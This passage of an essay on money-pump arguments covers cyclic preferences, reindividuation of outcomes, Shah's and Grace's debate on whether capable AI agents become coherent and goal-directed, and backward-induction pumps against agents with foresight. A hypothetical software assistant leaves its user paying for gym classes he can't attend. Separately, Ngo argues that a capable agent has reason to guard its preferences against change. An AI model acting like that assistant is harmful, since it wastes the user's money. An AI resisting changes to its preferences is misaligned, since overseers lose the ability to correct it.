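| **Loop** | The agent makes all three swaps at $1 each and ends up with A and $7. | The agent makes all three swaps free of charge, without minding the effort, and ends up with A and $10. |
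| **No loop** | A shopper pays $40 for a kettle that she could have had for $30 in the same shop. | The agent pays $1 to swap A for C, and then stops with C and $9. |

The agent that stops at C has spent a dollar, but it prefers C with $9 to A with $10, and it had no cheaper way to get C. It still has a preference cycle, and it would be tempted again if the trader offered it B. Its preferences are the same in all three cases, and only the fee and the stopping point differ, so we can't infer from the cycle alone that an agent will go round in circles or lose value.

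The shopper, on the other hand, need not have cyclic preferences. She may have failed to notice the second shelf, in which case her preferences could satisfy every axiom and her fault, if she has one, is inattention. Gustafsson therefore counts a loss against an agent's preferences only if the agent knows what decisions it faces. Cyclic preferences can also make an agent lose value without going round a loop. In a pump that Gustafsson uses against agents that plan ahead, the agent pays at the first offer and goes straight from A to A−, without ever holding B or C.

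### What a loop can cost

The amount an agent can lose on a loop depends on what it would pay for each step. Let w(x, y) be the most the agent would pay to move from x to y. If this number is negative, someone would have to pay the agent to move. Assume that w(y, x) = −w(x, y), so the agent would demand as much to move back as it would pay to move there. Assume also that these amounts don't depend on how much money the agent has.

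Suppose the agent would pay up to $1 for each step of the standard loop:

w(A, C) + w(C, B) + w(B, A) = $1 + $1 + $1 = $3.

A trader can collect almost $3 per lap from this agent. If the trader charges 99 cents for each swap, the agent will strictly prefer every trade and lose $2.97 per lap.

Now consider an agent that would pay $2 to move from C to B and $1 to move from B to A, but would have to receive $3 to move from A to C:

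w(A, C) + w(C, B) + w(B, A) = −$3 + $2 + $1 = $0.

A trader can lead this agent round the same loop. He pays it $3 to take C, then charges it $2 for B and $1 for A. The agent is back at A with the same money it started with, and it could repeat the loop any number of times without becoming poorer.

We can describe the second agent by giving each option a number, with u(C) = 0, u(B) = 2 and u(A) = 3. Each payment is then the difference between two of these numbers. No such numbers exist for the first agent. The general result is that the payments round every loop sum to zero exactly when there is a function u such that, for all options x and y,

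w(x, y) = u(y) − u(x).

To prove this, suppose first that such a function exists. Take any loop x₁ → x₂ → … → xₙ → x₁. The payments round it are

[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + [u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + … + [u(x₁) − u(xₙ)].

Each u(xᵢ) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels and the total is zero.

For the other direction, suppose that the payments round every loop sum to zero. Choose any option o as a reference point, and let u(x) be what the agent would pay to move from o to x, so that u(x) = w(o, x). Now take any x and y, and go round the loop o → x → y → o. By assumption,

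w(o, x) + w(x, y) + w(y, o) = 0.

Since w(y, o) = −w(o, y), we can rearrange this as

w(x, y) = w(o, y) − w(o, x) = u(y) − u(x),

which completes the proof. A different reference point would only add the same constant to every value of u, just as measuring hills from a valley floor instead of from sea level changes all their heights by the same amount. The proof uses loops of only three steps, so if all of those sum to zero, all longer loops do too.

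A strict preference cycle always fails this test. If A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, and the agent would pay something to trade for whatever it prefers, then all three payments round the loop are positive and can't sum to zero. Reversing a loop changes the sign of each payment, so if the payments sum to −$3, the trader can take $3 from the agent by leading it the other way.

An agent can also fail the test without a cycle in its preferences over A, B and C. Suppose the agent whose payments summed to zero would now accept $1 instead of $3 to move from A to C. It still prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C. But if it starts with A and $10, it takes $1 to move to C, pays $2 to move to B, pays $1 to move back to A, and ends up with A and $8.

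The fault appears once the states include money, as they do on nostalgebraist's corkscrew. This agent is indifferent between A with $10 and C with $11, between C with $11 and B with $9, and between B with $9 and A with $8. Yet it prefers A with $10 to A with $8, which violates transitivity. If a function u exists, however, we can give every combination of an item x and an amount of money m the value u(x) + m. The agent then prefers one combination to another exactly when its value is higher, so no series of preferred moves can lower the value of what it holds. The proof covers only outcomes that are certain, so u need not be a full utility function in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense.

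Real people often break the assumption that w(y, x) = −w(x, y). Suppose a woman would pay at most $3 for a mug but, once she owned it, would not sell it for less than $5. Buying the mug and selling it again is a loop of two steps, and her payments sum to $3 − $5 = −$2. No function u fits these payments, but a trader can't make money from her on this loop, because he would lose $2 by selling her the mug for $3 and buying it back for $5. Without the assumption, a trader can't make money from an agent on a loop as long as the agent's payments don't sum to more than zero, even if no function u fits them.

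The assumption about wealth matters because the agent pays for its swaps one after another. If it would pay less for each swap as its money ran out, the prices it quotes with $10 in hand would overstate what a trader could collect from it over many laps.

### Cycles that never leak

An agent with cyclic preferences may never lose value, because nobody charges it for trades or because it refuses to trade. Gustafsson (2013) argued that its preferences are still irrational, and that the series of trades in the money pump was a distraction. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, and Piper (2014), in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, both set out and criticise his argument.

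In Gustafsson's version, the department head offers Mr. S. a single choice among all three posts, with no swaps or fees. Mr. S. must take one post, and whichever he takes, he prefers another. If it is irrational to choose something when one prefers an available alternative, he can't choose rationally. The usual objections to the money pump are that he might notice what the department head is doing or resolve beforehand to stop trading. Neither helps him here, because he has only one choice to make.

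Davidson and colleagues had already made the same complaint about Mr. S., and Gustafsson notes that Tullock argued along similar lines in 1964. The argument doesn't show that Mr. S. loses value. If he takes the full professorship, he hasn't ended up with a worse version of something he could have had. He has only failed the looser test, which every choice from a preference cycle must fail. Gustafsson thinks this is exactly what is wrong with the preferences, because it means they can't guide a choice. Someone who finds nothing wrong with the cycle can answer that Gustafsson has only redescribed it.

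Levy replies that Mr. S.'s cyclic preferences concern two posts at a time. The department head can force him to take one of the three, but it doesn't follow that he will then prefer one of the others. That follows only if his preferences between pairs settle what he prefers when all three are on offer. Levy finds this assumption in the weak axiom of revealed preference, which some decision theorists accept. Under this axiom, someone who chooses a over b in any situation may never choose b when a is also available.

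Levy's example is Maurice, a character invented by the philosopher John Broome. Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering in the Alps. He prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down the mountains to stay at home would seem cowardly. But he prefers staying at home to visiting Rome. These preferences form the standard cycle, with Rome as A, mountaineering as B and home as C. When Maurice can have any of the three, he may happily choose Rome, since going there instead of the mountains seems cultured rather than cowardly.

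Maurice's case doesn't settle much on its own, because it may not contain a cycle. Staying at home as a coward and staying at home with no mountains to avoid are arguably different options, and if we treat them as different, his preferences form a consistent ranking. Levy recognises this, but he also accepts Broome's point that if we could explain away every apparent cycle this way, the rule against cycles would forbid nothing. He therefore turns to an agent that sees no relevant difference between choosing C rather than A and choosing C rather than B. He argues that even this agent might view C differently when both A and B are available, and could then choose A without wishing that it had chosen C.

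Levy doesn't explain why the agent's view of C would change. If it makes no difference which of A and B the agent gives up, it is hard to see what new consideration appears when it gives up both. But his reply allows that the agent may still be irrational, and denies only that the all-at-once argument shows why. To answer Levy, Gustafsson needs the premise that adding a third option doesn't change preferences between the first two. That premise is plausible in most cases, but anyone who doubts the rule against cycles has similar grounds for doubting the premise.

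Piper objects that a single choice can't reveal a cycle. If Mr. S. chooses only once, the post he takes is the one he most prefers, and nothing in the choice indicates that he would rather have another. To have ranked another post higher, he must have compared the posts earlier, which would bring back the sequence that Gustafsson tried to remove.

Piper acknowledges that this point assumes the theory of revealed preference, which holds that people's choices reveal their preferences. Without that theory, the objection is much weaker. Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to rank options in a certain way if one compared them. On this view, Mr. S. could have all three dispositions when he walks into the department head's office, before he has chosen anything. This fits the distinction between a preference cycle, which concerns what an agent prefers, and a behavioural loop, which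 concerns what it does.

In a footnote, nostalgebraist tentatively suggests that the real reason to avoid cyclic preferences may be that we can't define planning for an agent that has them. To plan, an agent has to work out which achievable outcome is best, and then how to reach it. The preferences A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A don't rank the outcomes from best to worst, so the agent has no best outcome to plan for. Nostalgebraist stresses that this is quite different from the complaint about money pumps. It would apply equally to an agent with endless energy and no interest in money.

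The agent faces this problem if it follows the choice rule that Davidson and colleagues accepted, which rules out every option in {A, B, C}. It can adopt another rule, such as the one Gustafsson uses to exclude A− while permitting A, B and C. It can then form a plan, but its preferences don't determine which of the three it should aim for.

Other rules are less safe. Under one from 1970 that Gustafsson mentions, the agent may choose any member of the smallest group of options such that it prefers nothing outside the group to anything inside it. Suppose the options are A, A−, B and C, and the agent prefers A to A−, A− to B, B to C, and C to A. Any smaller group leaves out an option that the agent prefers to one of the group's members, so the rule permits all four. The agent can therefore lose value in a single choice, without a trader or a loop, by taking A− when it could have taken A.

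## When a loss can be redescribed as a price worth paying

An agent loses value only if it ends up with less of something it wants, so an agent accused of losing value can answer that it got what it paid for. Suppose a woman has cyclic preferences, preferring San Jose to Berkeley, Berkeley to San Francisco, and San Francisco to San Jose. Starting in San Jose, she takes a taxi to San Francisco, another to Berkeley and a third back to San Jose. Each ride costs $50, the fare Richard Ngo uses in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), so she ends up back where she started with $150 less.

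In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this traveller as an example of incoherence. Stuart Armstrong answered that a person can have good reasons for making the same trips. Someone who lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and likes to spend weekends in San Jose will travel between the three cities for years and pay every time. Each ride takes her where she wants to be then, so she isn't wasting her money.

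*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline could claim to have pumped her for money, but that wouldn't worry her, because she wanted to spend some time in Paris and then go home.

### Ranking states and ranking histories

Yudkowsky and Armstrong disagree about what the traveller is choosing between. She might rank states, meaning ways the world could be at one moment. If she likes money, she prefers being in San Jose with $1,000 to being there with $850. Or she might rank histories, meaning ways the world could unfold over time. She could then sensibly prefer a week in three cities at a cost of $150 to a week in San Jose.

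Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't settle whether she should rank states or histories, because the outcomes it starts from can be either. Ngo argues that insisting on states rules out ordinary goals. For example, an author may want at least one person to read her book in each of the next thousand years. No single moment contains enough information to tell whether she succeeded, because by the last year the records of earlier years may be lost or forged. Ngo credits another example to Rohin Shah, also an AI safety researcher. A musician wants to play a great song from beginning to end, and would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing that he had played the rest.

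A traveller's round trip also doesn't show that her preferences over states are cyclic. Ngo points out that she never returns to exactly the state she left. She is slightly older, she remembers the rides, and she may have caught the sun on the way. Strictly, then, she has moved from A to C to B to a new state A′.

We normally ignore such differences. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we call her inconsistent, although the second ice cream comes with a memory of having refused the first. But an agent can care a great deal about that memory without violating any axiom. Ngo later said he was no longer confident in his definitions of coherence over states and over histories, though he stood by the broad argument.

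### Why ranking histories excludes no behaviour

If we let the traveller rank histories, we have to let everyone do so, and Shah showed how far this goes. Take any agent and suppose we know what it would do in every situation. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a an action. Define

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would do a after h, and U(h, a) = 0 otherwise,

and add up the scores over the agent's life. If its life lasts N steps, it scores N by behaving as it does. Any other course of action departs from its usual behaviour at least once, so it scores N − 1 at most. The agent therefore maximises this function, whatever it does. The taxi traveller maximises hers by taking all three taxis, and a robot that lies on the floor and twitches maximises one that rewards exactly those twitches.

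The construction needs a small change if the agent can affect how long it lives. Suppose its usual behaviour would end its life after three steps, for a score of 3, while departing from that behaviour once, at step two, would let it live for ten steps and score 9. To stop the agent from gaining by departing, we can give it no points from its first departure onwards, so that departing at step two earns only the 1 point from step one.

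Shah objects that coherence, understood this way, excludes no behaviour. He was challenging the argument that a very intelligent AI system would be coherent and would therefore pursue goals in a recognisable and possibly dangerous way. The twitching robot is coherent in the representable sense, but it pursues nothing we would ordinarily call a goal.

But cyclic preferences over histories are still possible, because the objection only concerns what behaviour can reveal. The traveller might prefer a year in San Jose to one in Berkeley, a year in Berkeley to one in San Francisco, and a year in San Francisco to one in San Jose. Those preferences violate transitivity just as Mr. S.'s do. She will live through next year only once, however, so an observer will see her choose one history and can always suppose it was her favourite. The axioms apply to everything she would choose if asked, including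 in choices she will never be offered.

Another objection is that nobody has preferences about complete histories, down to the position of every leaf. If we had to consult such preferences before deciding anything, decision theory would be useless, and the money pump, which needs an agent to make several decisions with the same preferences, would be impossible. The usual remedy is to sort histories into large groups, such as all those in which a person wears a red shirt next Monday and has $1,000. She is indifferent between histories within a group, so we can treat the group as a single outcome. This makes the theory usable again, but someone still has to decide which differences the groups may ignore, and the traveller's defence depends on that decision.

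### Broome's limit on telling outcomes apart

Philosophers call the traveller's defence reindividuation. When someone appears to break a rule of rationality, her defender describes the outcomes in finer detail until the violation disappears. Filipović, in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, criticises attempts to rescue rules such as transitivity this way, and cites John Broome's warning that such attempts can leave the rules with no content.

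The rescue works for Broome's Maurice, with his cycle of Rome, mountaineering and staying at home. Once we divide staying at home into "home, having turned down Rome" and "home, having turned down the mountains", he has this ranking:

home, having turned down Rome ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home, having turned down the mountains.

Transitivity now requires only that he prefer the first kind of evening at home to the last. Nobody can test this by giving him a choice between the two, because the kind of evening he gets depends on what other options he had.

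Broome answers the threat of empty rules by saying that we should distinguish two outcomes only if it is rational to care about the difference between them. Maurice passes this test if he can reasonably mind being a coward, since he was a coward only when he turned down the mountains. Armstrong's commuter also passes, because a weekend in San Jose differs from a working day there. A traveller fails if she says that San Jose is better after three taxi rides than after none but can't say what makes it better. We should treat her as having returned to the same outcome with $150 less.

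This answer requires a judgement about what people may reasonably want, which many decision theorists hoped to avoid. A moderate Humean (after David Hume) holds that rationality accepts any coherent set of preferences, whatever they are for. Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be Moderate?*, argued that this position is unstable. If moderate Humeans allow every distinction between outcomes, coherence forbids nothing, so they must accept any preferences. If they disallow some distinctions, they admit that certain preferences are unreasonable in themselves.

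*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2018) defends the moderate Humean. It starts from standard decision theory's existing assumption that the description of a decision problem captures everything relevant. One could develop this by letting what the agent cares about determine which differences are relevant. If the traveller doesn't care how many taxis she has taken, the number isn't part of her decision problem, and she can't bring it up later to excuse the fares. Transitivity would then rule out some preferences without anyone else telling her what to want. But this works only if she has a settled view about taxi rides before anyone challenges her, and some people will form one only when challenged.

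Armstrong describes how much room this leaves for interpretation. Suppose a man wants a certain amount of company each week, so he seeks people out on some days and avoids them on others. We could call this a mistake and tell him to decide whether he likes company. We could accept it as a genuine preference about his weekly average. Or we could treat company as a means to something else, such as feeling connected, in which case anything that produces the feeling should satisfy him. If we are too quick to call such patterns mistakes, we will leave him with hardly any preferences, but if we accept them too readily, we will count every passing mood as a genuine preference.

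Even the fee can be redescribed. Money-pump arguments use money because one dollar is as good as another, but a collector may not regard a coin as returned when someone gives him a different coin of the same value. Broome's test depends on whether he could reasonably care which coin he has, and a collector clearly could.

### Asking about one fixed date

Steven Byrnes takes a different approach in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, which avoids having to decide what is reasonable. He discusses a restaurant customer from Yudkowsky's essay who goes round in circles, paying a cent each time to swap one pizza for another. Yudkowsky assumes that the customer cares which pizza he ends up eating. Byrnes instead imagines a customer who has no interest in pizza but enjoys making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen. This customer gets the entertainment he wanted at a low price.

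Byrnes therefore separates preferences about future states from all other kinds. An agent with preferences about future states judges a course of action by how the world is after it ends, ideally long after. Other agents may also care about what happens along the way. An observer who sees an agent make a circular series of payments can conclude that it has served its own preferences badly only if those preferences are all about future states.

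This suggests a test in which the agent trades claims to outcomes on one fixed date, as the tenant did with her bookings for next year's flat. Suppose a woman has a ticket that entitles her to a red shirt next Monday. For that Monday, she prefers red to green, green to yellow, and yellow to red. She also prefers more money to less, but would pay a dollar to wear red instead of green.

| Trade | Ticket for Monday | Money |
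|---|---|---|
| None yet | Red | $10 |
| Red for yellow, free | Yellow | $10 |
| Yellow for green, free | Green | $10 |
| Green for red, for $1 | Red | $9 |

On Monday she wears a red shirt and has $9. If she had refused every trade, she would have worn the same shirt on the same day and had $10.

The taxi traveller could say that she had enjoyed some time in San Francisco and Berkeley, but the ticket holder can't say anything similar, because she never wears the yellow shirt or the green one. She also can't say that a red shirt on one day differs from a red shirt on another, since every ticket is for the same Monday. A man who pays to change into green at weekends and back into red on weekdays doesn't have this problem, because he wears each shirt on the days he prefers it.

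The ticket argument still treats outcomes as histories, but it groups together all the histories in which the woman wears a given shirt on Monday and has a given amount of money. It assumes that she doesn't care how she got the ticket. If she enjoys swapping tickets, then "red, after three pleasant swaps" may be worth more to her than "red, after none", and a dollar may be a fair price for the enjoyment.

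An exploiter can sometimes rule out such a hobby as the explanation for a loss by making it one of the prizes. Suppose the traveller loves riding in taxis. The exploiter can offer her vouchers for three ways to spend next Saturday: touring the three cities by taxi, going to the beach, or going to the cinema. If she prefers the tour to the beach, the beach to the cinema, and the cinema to the tour, she will pay to trade her vouchers in a circle. Her love of taxis doesn't explain this loss, because she can trade vouchers without riding in one. If her preferences among the three Saturdays don't form a circle, she is just paying for taxi rides she enjoys. An agent that enjoys every kind of exchange would also escape this trick, though it is hard to think of a real person like that.

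The test applies only to agents that care how things stand on the chosen date, and many human aims aren't like that. The musician doesn't aim to be playing a last note at ten o'clock. So the ticket holder's loss doesn't show that everyone who pays to go in circles is losing value, and the axioms don't require anyone to have preferences about next Monday's shirt. But most people do care where they will live next year and how much they will have in the bank. For them, a cycle can cause a loss of value that no plausible redescription removes.

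### Learning to enjoy the fares

In all of these cases the agent's preferences stay the same, and an observer tries to work out what they are. An agent might instead change its preferences to suit its behaviour. Suppose the taxi traveller hates paying the fares but is attached to her cycle. She takes a pill that makes her enjoy handing money to taxi drivers. From then on, each $50 fare buys her something she likes, so it no longer counts as a loss.

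If she minds paying the fares, she loses value, even if an observer says they might be worth it to her. Taking a pill that stops her minding is different because it changes her preferences. But we get different results depending on whether we assess the pill by her preferences before or after she takes it.

Suppose that on Sunday, before taking the pill, she prefers being in San Jose with $1,000 to being there with $850, and places no value on enjoying fares. She can stay where she is, take the three taxis, or take the pill and then the three taxis. On Sunday she considers the two taxi plans equally bad and staying put better than both. If she takes the pill, she has nothing to regret by the preferences she has on Monday. But a leak is a loss compared with a plan that was available at the start, so it seems right to judge it by her Sunday preferences, under which taking the pill doesn't avoid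 the loss.

She might already want the pleasure that the pill would give her, in which case the $150 is what she pays for it. But if a pill can make her love paying fares, another could presumably make her content to stay in San Jose, letting her enjoy herself and keep the $150. The defence works only if she wants this particular pleasure, or if nothing cheaper would please her as much.

Ngo notes that no coherence theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time, but he adds that the better an agent is at satisfying its preferences, the more reason it has to preserve them. An agent with no power over the world loses nothing when its preferences change, because it could not have acted on the old ones. Judged by its current preferences, though, an agent that could arrange the world exactly as it liked could only lose by changing them, so a capable traveller should be wary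 of the pill.

### The cycle or the dislike of paying

This leaves the question of why the traveller should hold on to her dislike of paying. In the three-swap pump, the states with money included form a cycle of four strict preferences:

A with $7 ≻ B with $8 ≻ C with $9 ≻ A with $10 ≻ A with $7.

The argument shows that the agent's three preferences among A, B and C and its preference for more money can't all fit in a transitive ranking. Giving up any one of the four would break the cycle, and the argument doesn't show which one to drop. An agent could reply that its preferences among A, B and C matter more to it than $3 does, and that it will stop minding the fees.

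An agent in this position can also dispute that it has lost anything. It has paid $3, but it has made three swaps that it valued at more than a dollar each. It can argue that if it should change its preferences because of the $3, it should also take the three improvements into account.

Suppose a man values an apple at exactly $1 and also at exactly $2. He is indifferent about swapping $1 for an apple, and about swapping the apple for $2. Together, these swaps gain him $1, so his valuations imply that he is indifferent to gaining a dollar. Making the swaps in reverse would lose him a dollar, so they imply that he is indifferent to that too. Repeating the swaps can gain or lose him any sum, so if he values everything else in dollars, his valuations imply that he is indifferent between any two things, just as every statement follows from a contradiction in classical logic. If he took all these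 implications seriously, he would see no more reason to become coherent than to become less coherent.

People don't reason like that. A man who has put two prices on an apple concludes that he has made a mistake about apples, not that he wouldn't mind losing his house. Grace leaves open whether an incoherent creature ought to reform by its own standards, but guesses that in practice such creatures often want to.

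The traveller also has a practical reason to keep her dislike of paying. She uses money for rent, food and nearly everything else she wants, and even if she stops minding the fares, they will still leave her less to spend on the rest. Her preference for San Francisco over San Jose affects far fewer of her other aims, so giving it up would usually interfere with them less. But a rich woman who considers her restlessness the best thing about her could reasonably keep it and pay the drivers. Armstrong says more generally that we use preferences about our own preferences to decide which of our inclinations are errors. He wouldn't want to lose his changing moods, though he would like more control over them.

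### Surviving in a hostile environment

Some people who find money pumps persuasive treat them as engineering or security advice rather than as arguments about which preferences are rational. They want to know what preferences an agent must have to keep its resources among others who would like to take them. On this reading, it doesn't matter whether the traveller enjoys paying the fares. If she has $1,500, she can go round ten times, and then she can't travel or pay her rent.

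On this reading, coherent preferences are necessary but not sufficient for safety from loss, since a thief can rob someone whose preferences are coherent. The agent also need not consider the loss bad. An agent that is glad to give away its time, energy and materials may be fully satisfied, but it will be a weaker competitor for those resources.

How much reason this gives the traveller to change her cyclic preferences depends on whether she has an easier way to avoid the loss. She could adopt a rule never to pay for a ride back to a city she has left the same day. That would stop this particular money pump without changing her preferences, and it might well be easier than working out what she wants.

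A related argument appeals to how agents come about. Natural selection favours animals that get food and have offspring, and some methods of training AI systems reward them for the results they achieve. Both processes penalise agents that lose resources by going round in circles, so they should tend to produce agents that act as though their wants were ranked. Shah's construction doesn't answer this argument, because few animals that care only about their own exact sequence of twitches would survive to breed. But the argument relies on a premise about what the process rewards, and that premise doesn't follow from the axioms. Human ancestors competed with rivals for a very long time, while it is an open question whether an artificial agent will face comparable competition before it is already powerful.

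### Grace's pressure towards coherence

Grace makes the fullest case that incoherence tends to correct itself. She accepts Shah's point that any behaviour could be coherent, but thinks it matters less than people suppose, because it shows only that coherence doesn't rule out any behaviour. Coherence might still make some behaviours much more likely than others.

She also argues that coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs an agent actually has, not on whether an observer can find a utility function that fits its behavior. She imagines a creature called Alex that lies on the ground twitching. If Alex wants exactly those twitches, it has no reason to change. If it twitches because its wants conflict, and it can notice this and act on it, it will change, even though an observer could have explained the twitching as coherent all along.

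Her example of two parked cars makes the same point about groups. The couple in one car are happy to sit there. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are stationary, but we expect the second to move once its couple settle their argument.

Suppose a software assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership whose extra classes he can't attend. The assistant may like agreeing to things, in which case the result is fine by its own standards. But suppose instead that it wants him to have a membership, a better membership, and money, and weighs these aims differently from one comparison to the next. Then its own preference for him to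 have money gives it a reason to change how it chooses.

Grace identifies three sources of pressure towards coherence: the agent may want to reform itself, its makers may want to improve it, and coherent rivals may outcompete it. She expects reform to leave an agent much the same, but with fewer conflicts. A creature that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on a rate of about twelve. It is unlikely to develop a craving for one exact sequence of red and blue balls. Because it will no longer work against itself, it should also pursue its aims more effectively, as a company does when it stops replacing its chief executive with someone who reverses every policy. Grace concludes that pressure towards coherence is probably also pressure towards goal-directed behaviour.

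She doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and she notes that humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years. The pressure may also be absent for a thing that has no preferences to begin with, and she and Shah turned out to largely agree on this point. Shah replied that the argument makes sense for an agent that already cares about something. He had been denying that intelligence alone logically implies that an agent cares about anything.

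Ngo's reply to Grace goes further and says that nobody knows what her claim means, rather than that it is false. Her argument needs preferences that are distinct from behaviour, since otherwise Shah's construction applies again and every agent is coherent. Yet Grace suggests that what should count as a preference depends on whether some feature of the creature tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. Ngo thinks this again defines preferences in terms of behaviour.

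Ngo compared expected utility with the health points that characters have in computer games. One could prove theorems about health points, for instance that it is always better to have more of them. Real people can also die from too much damage, but it doesn't follow that they have health points. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a theorem that let doctors use such points to allocate treatment would be a great advance, even if it left "damage" undefined. Ngo agreed that the points might help doctors set priorities, but said they wouldn't help anyone design an artificial liver, which requires knowledge of cells and tissues.

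The example of the parked cars answers part of this objection. The second couple's conflict is real, and we could discover it before the car moves by asking each of them where they want to go. We could also ask the taxi traveller whether she minds the fares. But Grace has to stipulate that the gym assistant prefers money to nothing and weighs its aims inconsistently. To apply her argument to a real system, someone would have to find the parts of its machinery that amount to those preferences, and the coherence theorems don't explain how to do that.

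## Whether planning ahead stops the loss

The agent in the three-swap pump loses $3 because it treats each offer as if it were the last. Schick objected that a person who sees what is coming "need not act as if he wore blinders" and can stop the pump by refusing to trade. Nostalgebraist also argues, in *a confusion about preference orderings*, that an agent able to plan would see where the trades lead and not start trading.

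A fair test of this objection has to assume that the agent knows every offer in advance, because the trader is not allowed to rely on information the agent lacks.

### Working back from the last offer

An agent with foresight can use backward induction, working out its last choice first and reasoning back to the present one. Suppose the trader charges only for the last swap, so the agent's preferences are A ≻ A− ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, and suppose it also prefers C to A−. The trading stops as soon as the agent refuses an offer.

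At the third offer, the agent would swap B for A−, because it prefers A−. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave it with A−, while refusing would leave it with C, which it prefers, so it would refuse. The first offer is then a choice between A and C, and the agent accepts. It ends up with C and has paid nothing. Schick was right that foresight defeats the standard money pump, although the agent does make one trade.

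The result is similar if the trader charges $1 for every swap. An agent that prefers C with $9 to A with $7 pays for the first swap and then stops. An agent that prefers A with $7 to C with $9 would accept the second and third offers if it made the first swap. It can see that this would leave it with A and $7, so it refuses the first swap and keeps A with $10.

In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), Rabinowicz shows that planning ahead protects the agent for cycles of any length and any number of rounds, if a refusal ends the trading. The agent correctly predicts where the first swap will lead and accepts the swap only if it prefers that outcome to what it already has, so it can't end up with something it likes less.

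### Paying at the start

This protection depends on the agent being able to keep A with a single refusal. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) remove the protection in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* by changing the order of the offers. The agent again starts with A, but now the trading ends when it accepts an offer, and it gets the next offer only if it refuses.

| Choice | If the agent accepts | If it refuses | Where it expects a refusal to lead | What it would do |
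|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | It has A− | It gets the second offer | B | Accept A− |
| Second | It has B | It gets the third offer | C | Accept B |
| Third | It has C | It keeps A | A | Accept C |

The agent accepts the first offer, even though this means paying to swap A for A−, which is just A with less money. It knows that at the third choice it would take C rather than keep A. The second choice would therefore be between B and C, and it would take B. So the first choice is between A− and B, and it prefers A−.

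The agent could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers. Instead, it in effect pays to protect itself from its own later choices, so it loses value after one choice, without going round a loop.

One could object that A was never available for free, because the agent couldn't rely on itself to refuse C. Gustafsson accepts that paying is sensible at the first choice, but he criticizes the agent's preferences. Only its preference for C over A, which is part of the cycle, prevents it from keeping A.

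The fee can also be much larger. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe a long series of offers in which the last is C for one cent, the one before it is B for two cents, the one before that is A for three cents, and so on. The first offer is A for $1,000,000.02. Each offer costs a cent more than the next, and the agent prefers its item to the next one enough to pay the extra cent. By backward induction, the agent takes the first offer and pays over a million dollars for what it already had.

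This assumes that the agent will pay another cent for the item it prefers, however much it already has to pay. Few people would do that. But an agent that will pay the extra cent only while the total stays below $500 would still be vulnerable to a shorter series that starts just under $500.

Rabinowicz had earlier described a case in which an agent misses out on a gain. The agent has A, and a trader offers to swap it for B, then B for C, then C for A+, which is A with a small bonus. Refusing any swap ends the trading. The agent prefers C even to A+, so it would refuse the third swap and keep C. It prefers B to C, so it would also refuse the second, and it prefers A to B, so it refuses the first. It therefore keeps A and misses the bonus, which it could have gained only by making all three swaps.

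### A trader who repeats his offers

Rabinowicz argued in 1995 that foresight stops the money pump, but two years later he found a pump that works against agents with foresight. It uses the same swaps as the standard pump and has three rounds. If the agent refuses an offer, the trader repeats it in the next round.

In the last round, the agent accepts whatever swap it is offered, because it prefers the new item and no more offers will follow. If it refuses a swap earlier, the trading therefore continues and the agent just makes one swap fewer in total. The agent ends up with A after no swaps, C after one, B after two and A− after three.

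If it has accepted the first offer, then in the second round accepting leads to A− and refusing leads to B, so it accepts. If it has refused the first offer, accepting in the second round leads to B and refusing leads to C, so it also accepts. At the start, then, accepting leads to A− and refusing leads to B, so it accepts all three offers and completes the loop.

Rabinowicz proves that the same thing happens with any number of rounds, as long as the agent knows the number and the fees never outweigh its preferences. One more swap now leaves the agent with something it prefers at the end, however many swaps it expects to make later.

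A commenter on nostalgebraist's post described another version of this pump, the pizza case. A customer cares only about which pizza he eats and how much money he has left. He prefers pizza A to B, B to C, and C to A, and would pay more than a dollar for each improvement. He can order any of the three and orders A. Before the kitchen starts cooking, the waiter gives him a fixed number of chances to switch to the pizza he prefers to his current order, for $1 each time.

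If he has one chance to switch, he pays $1 to switch to C. He could have ordered C in the first place, so he leaks. But if he had ordered C, he would have paid to switch to B, and if he had ordered B, he would have paid to switch to A. John Cantwell designed a money pump with the same structure. It always produces a leak, but it doesn't count as exploitation under Gustafsson's narrower test, because the agent doesn't always pay for what it had at the start.

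The commenter thought that a customer who knew he had two chances to switch would refuse the first and switch at the last minute, and would do the same with any larger number he knew in advance. Backward induction gives a different answer. If he refuses the first of two chances, he ends up with C and pays $1. If he takes it, he ends up with B and pays $2, an outcome he prefers. With three chances, he switches every time and pays $3 to end up with the pizza he first ordered. Waiting doesn't help, because the waiter is a persistent trader.

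If the waiter instead keeps offering changes until the customer refuses one, a customer who always switches will pay forever and never eat, as the commenter pointed out. Backward induction can't start in the usual way, because there is no last offer. But a customer who foresees that he would accept every later offer has a good reason to refuse the present one, since any pizza is better than endless bills and no dinner. Gustafsson uses this reasoning to show that rationality can't require an agent to accept every offer in an endless series like this.

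The customer also can't simply plan to refuse every offer, because if he expects to refuse the next one, he prefers to pay a dollar now for a better pizza. If he expects to accept the next offer and refuse the one after, he does better to refuse now, because two changes from A would bring him to B. Both policies are consistent, and he pays one dollar under the first and nothing under the second.

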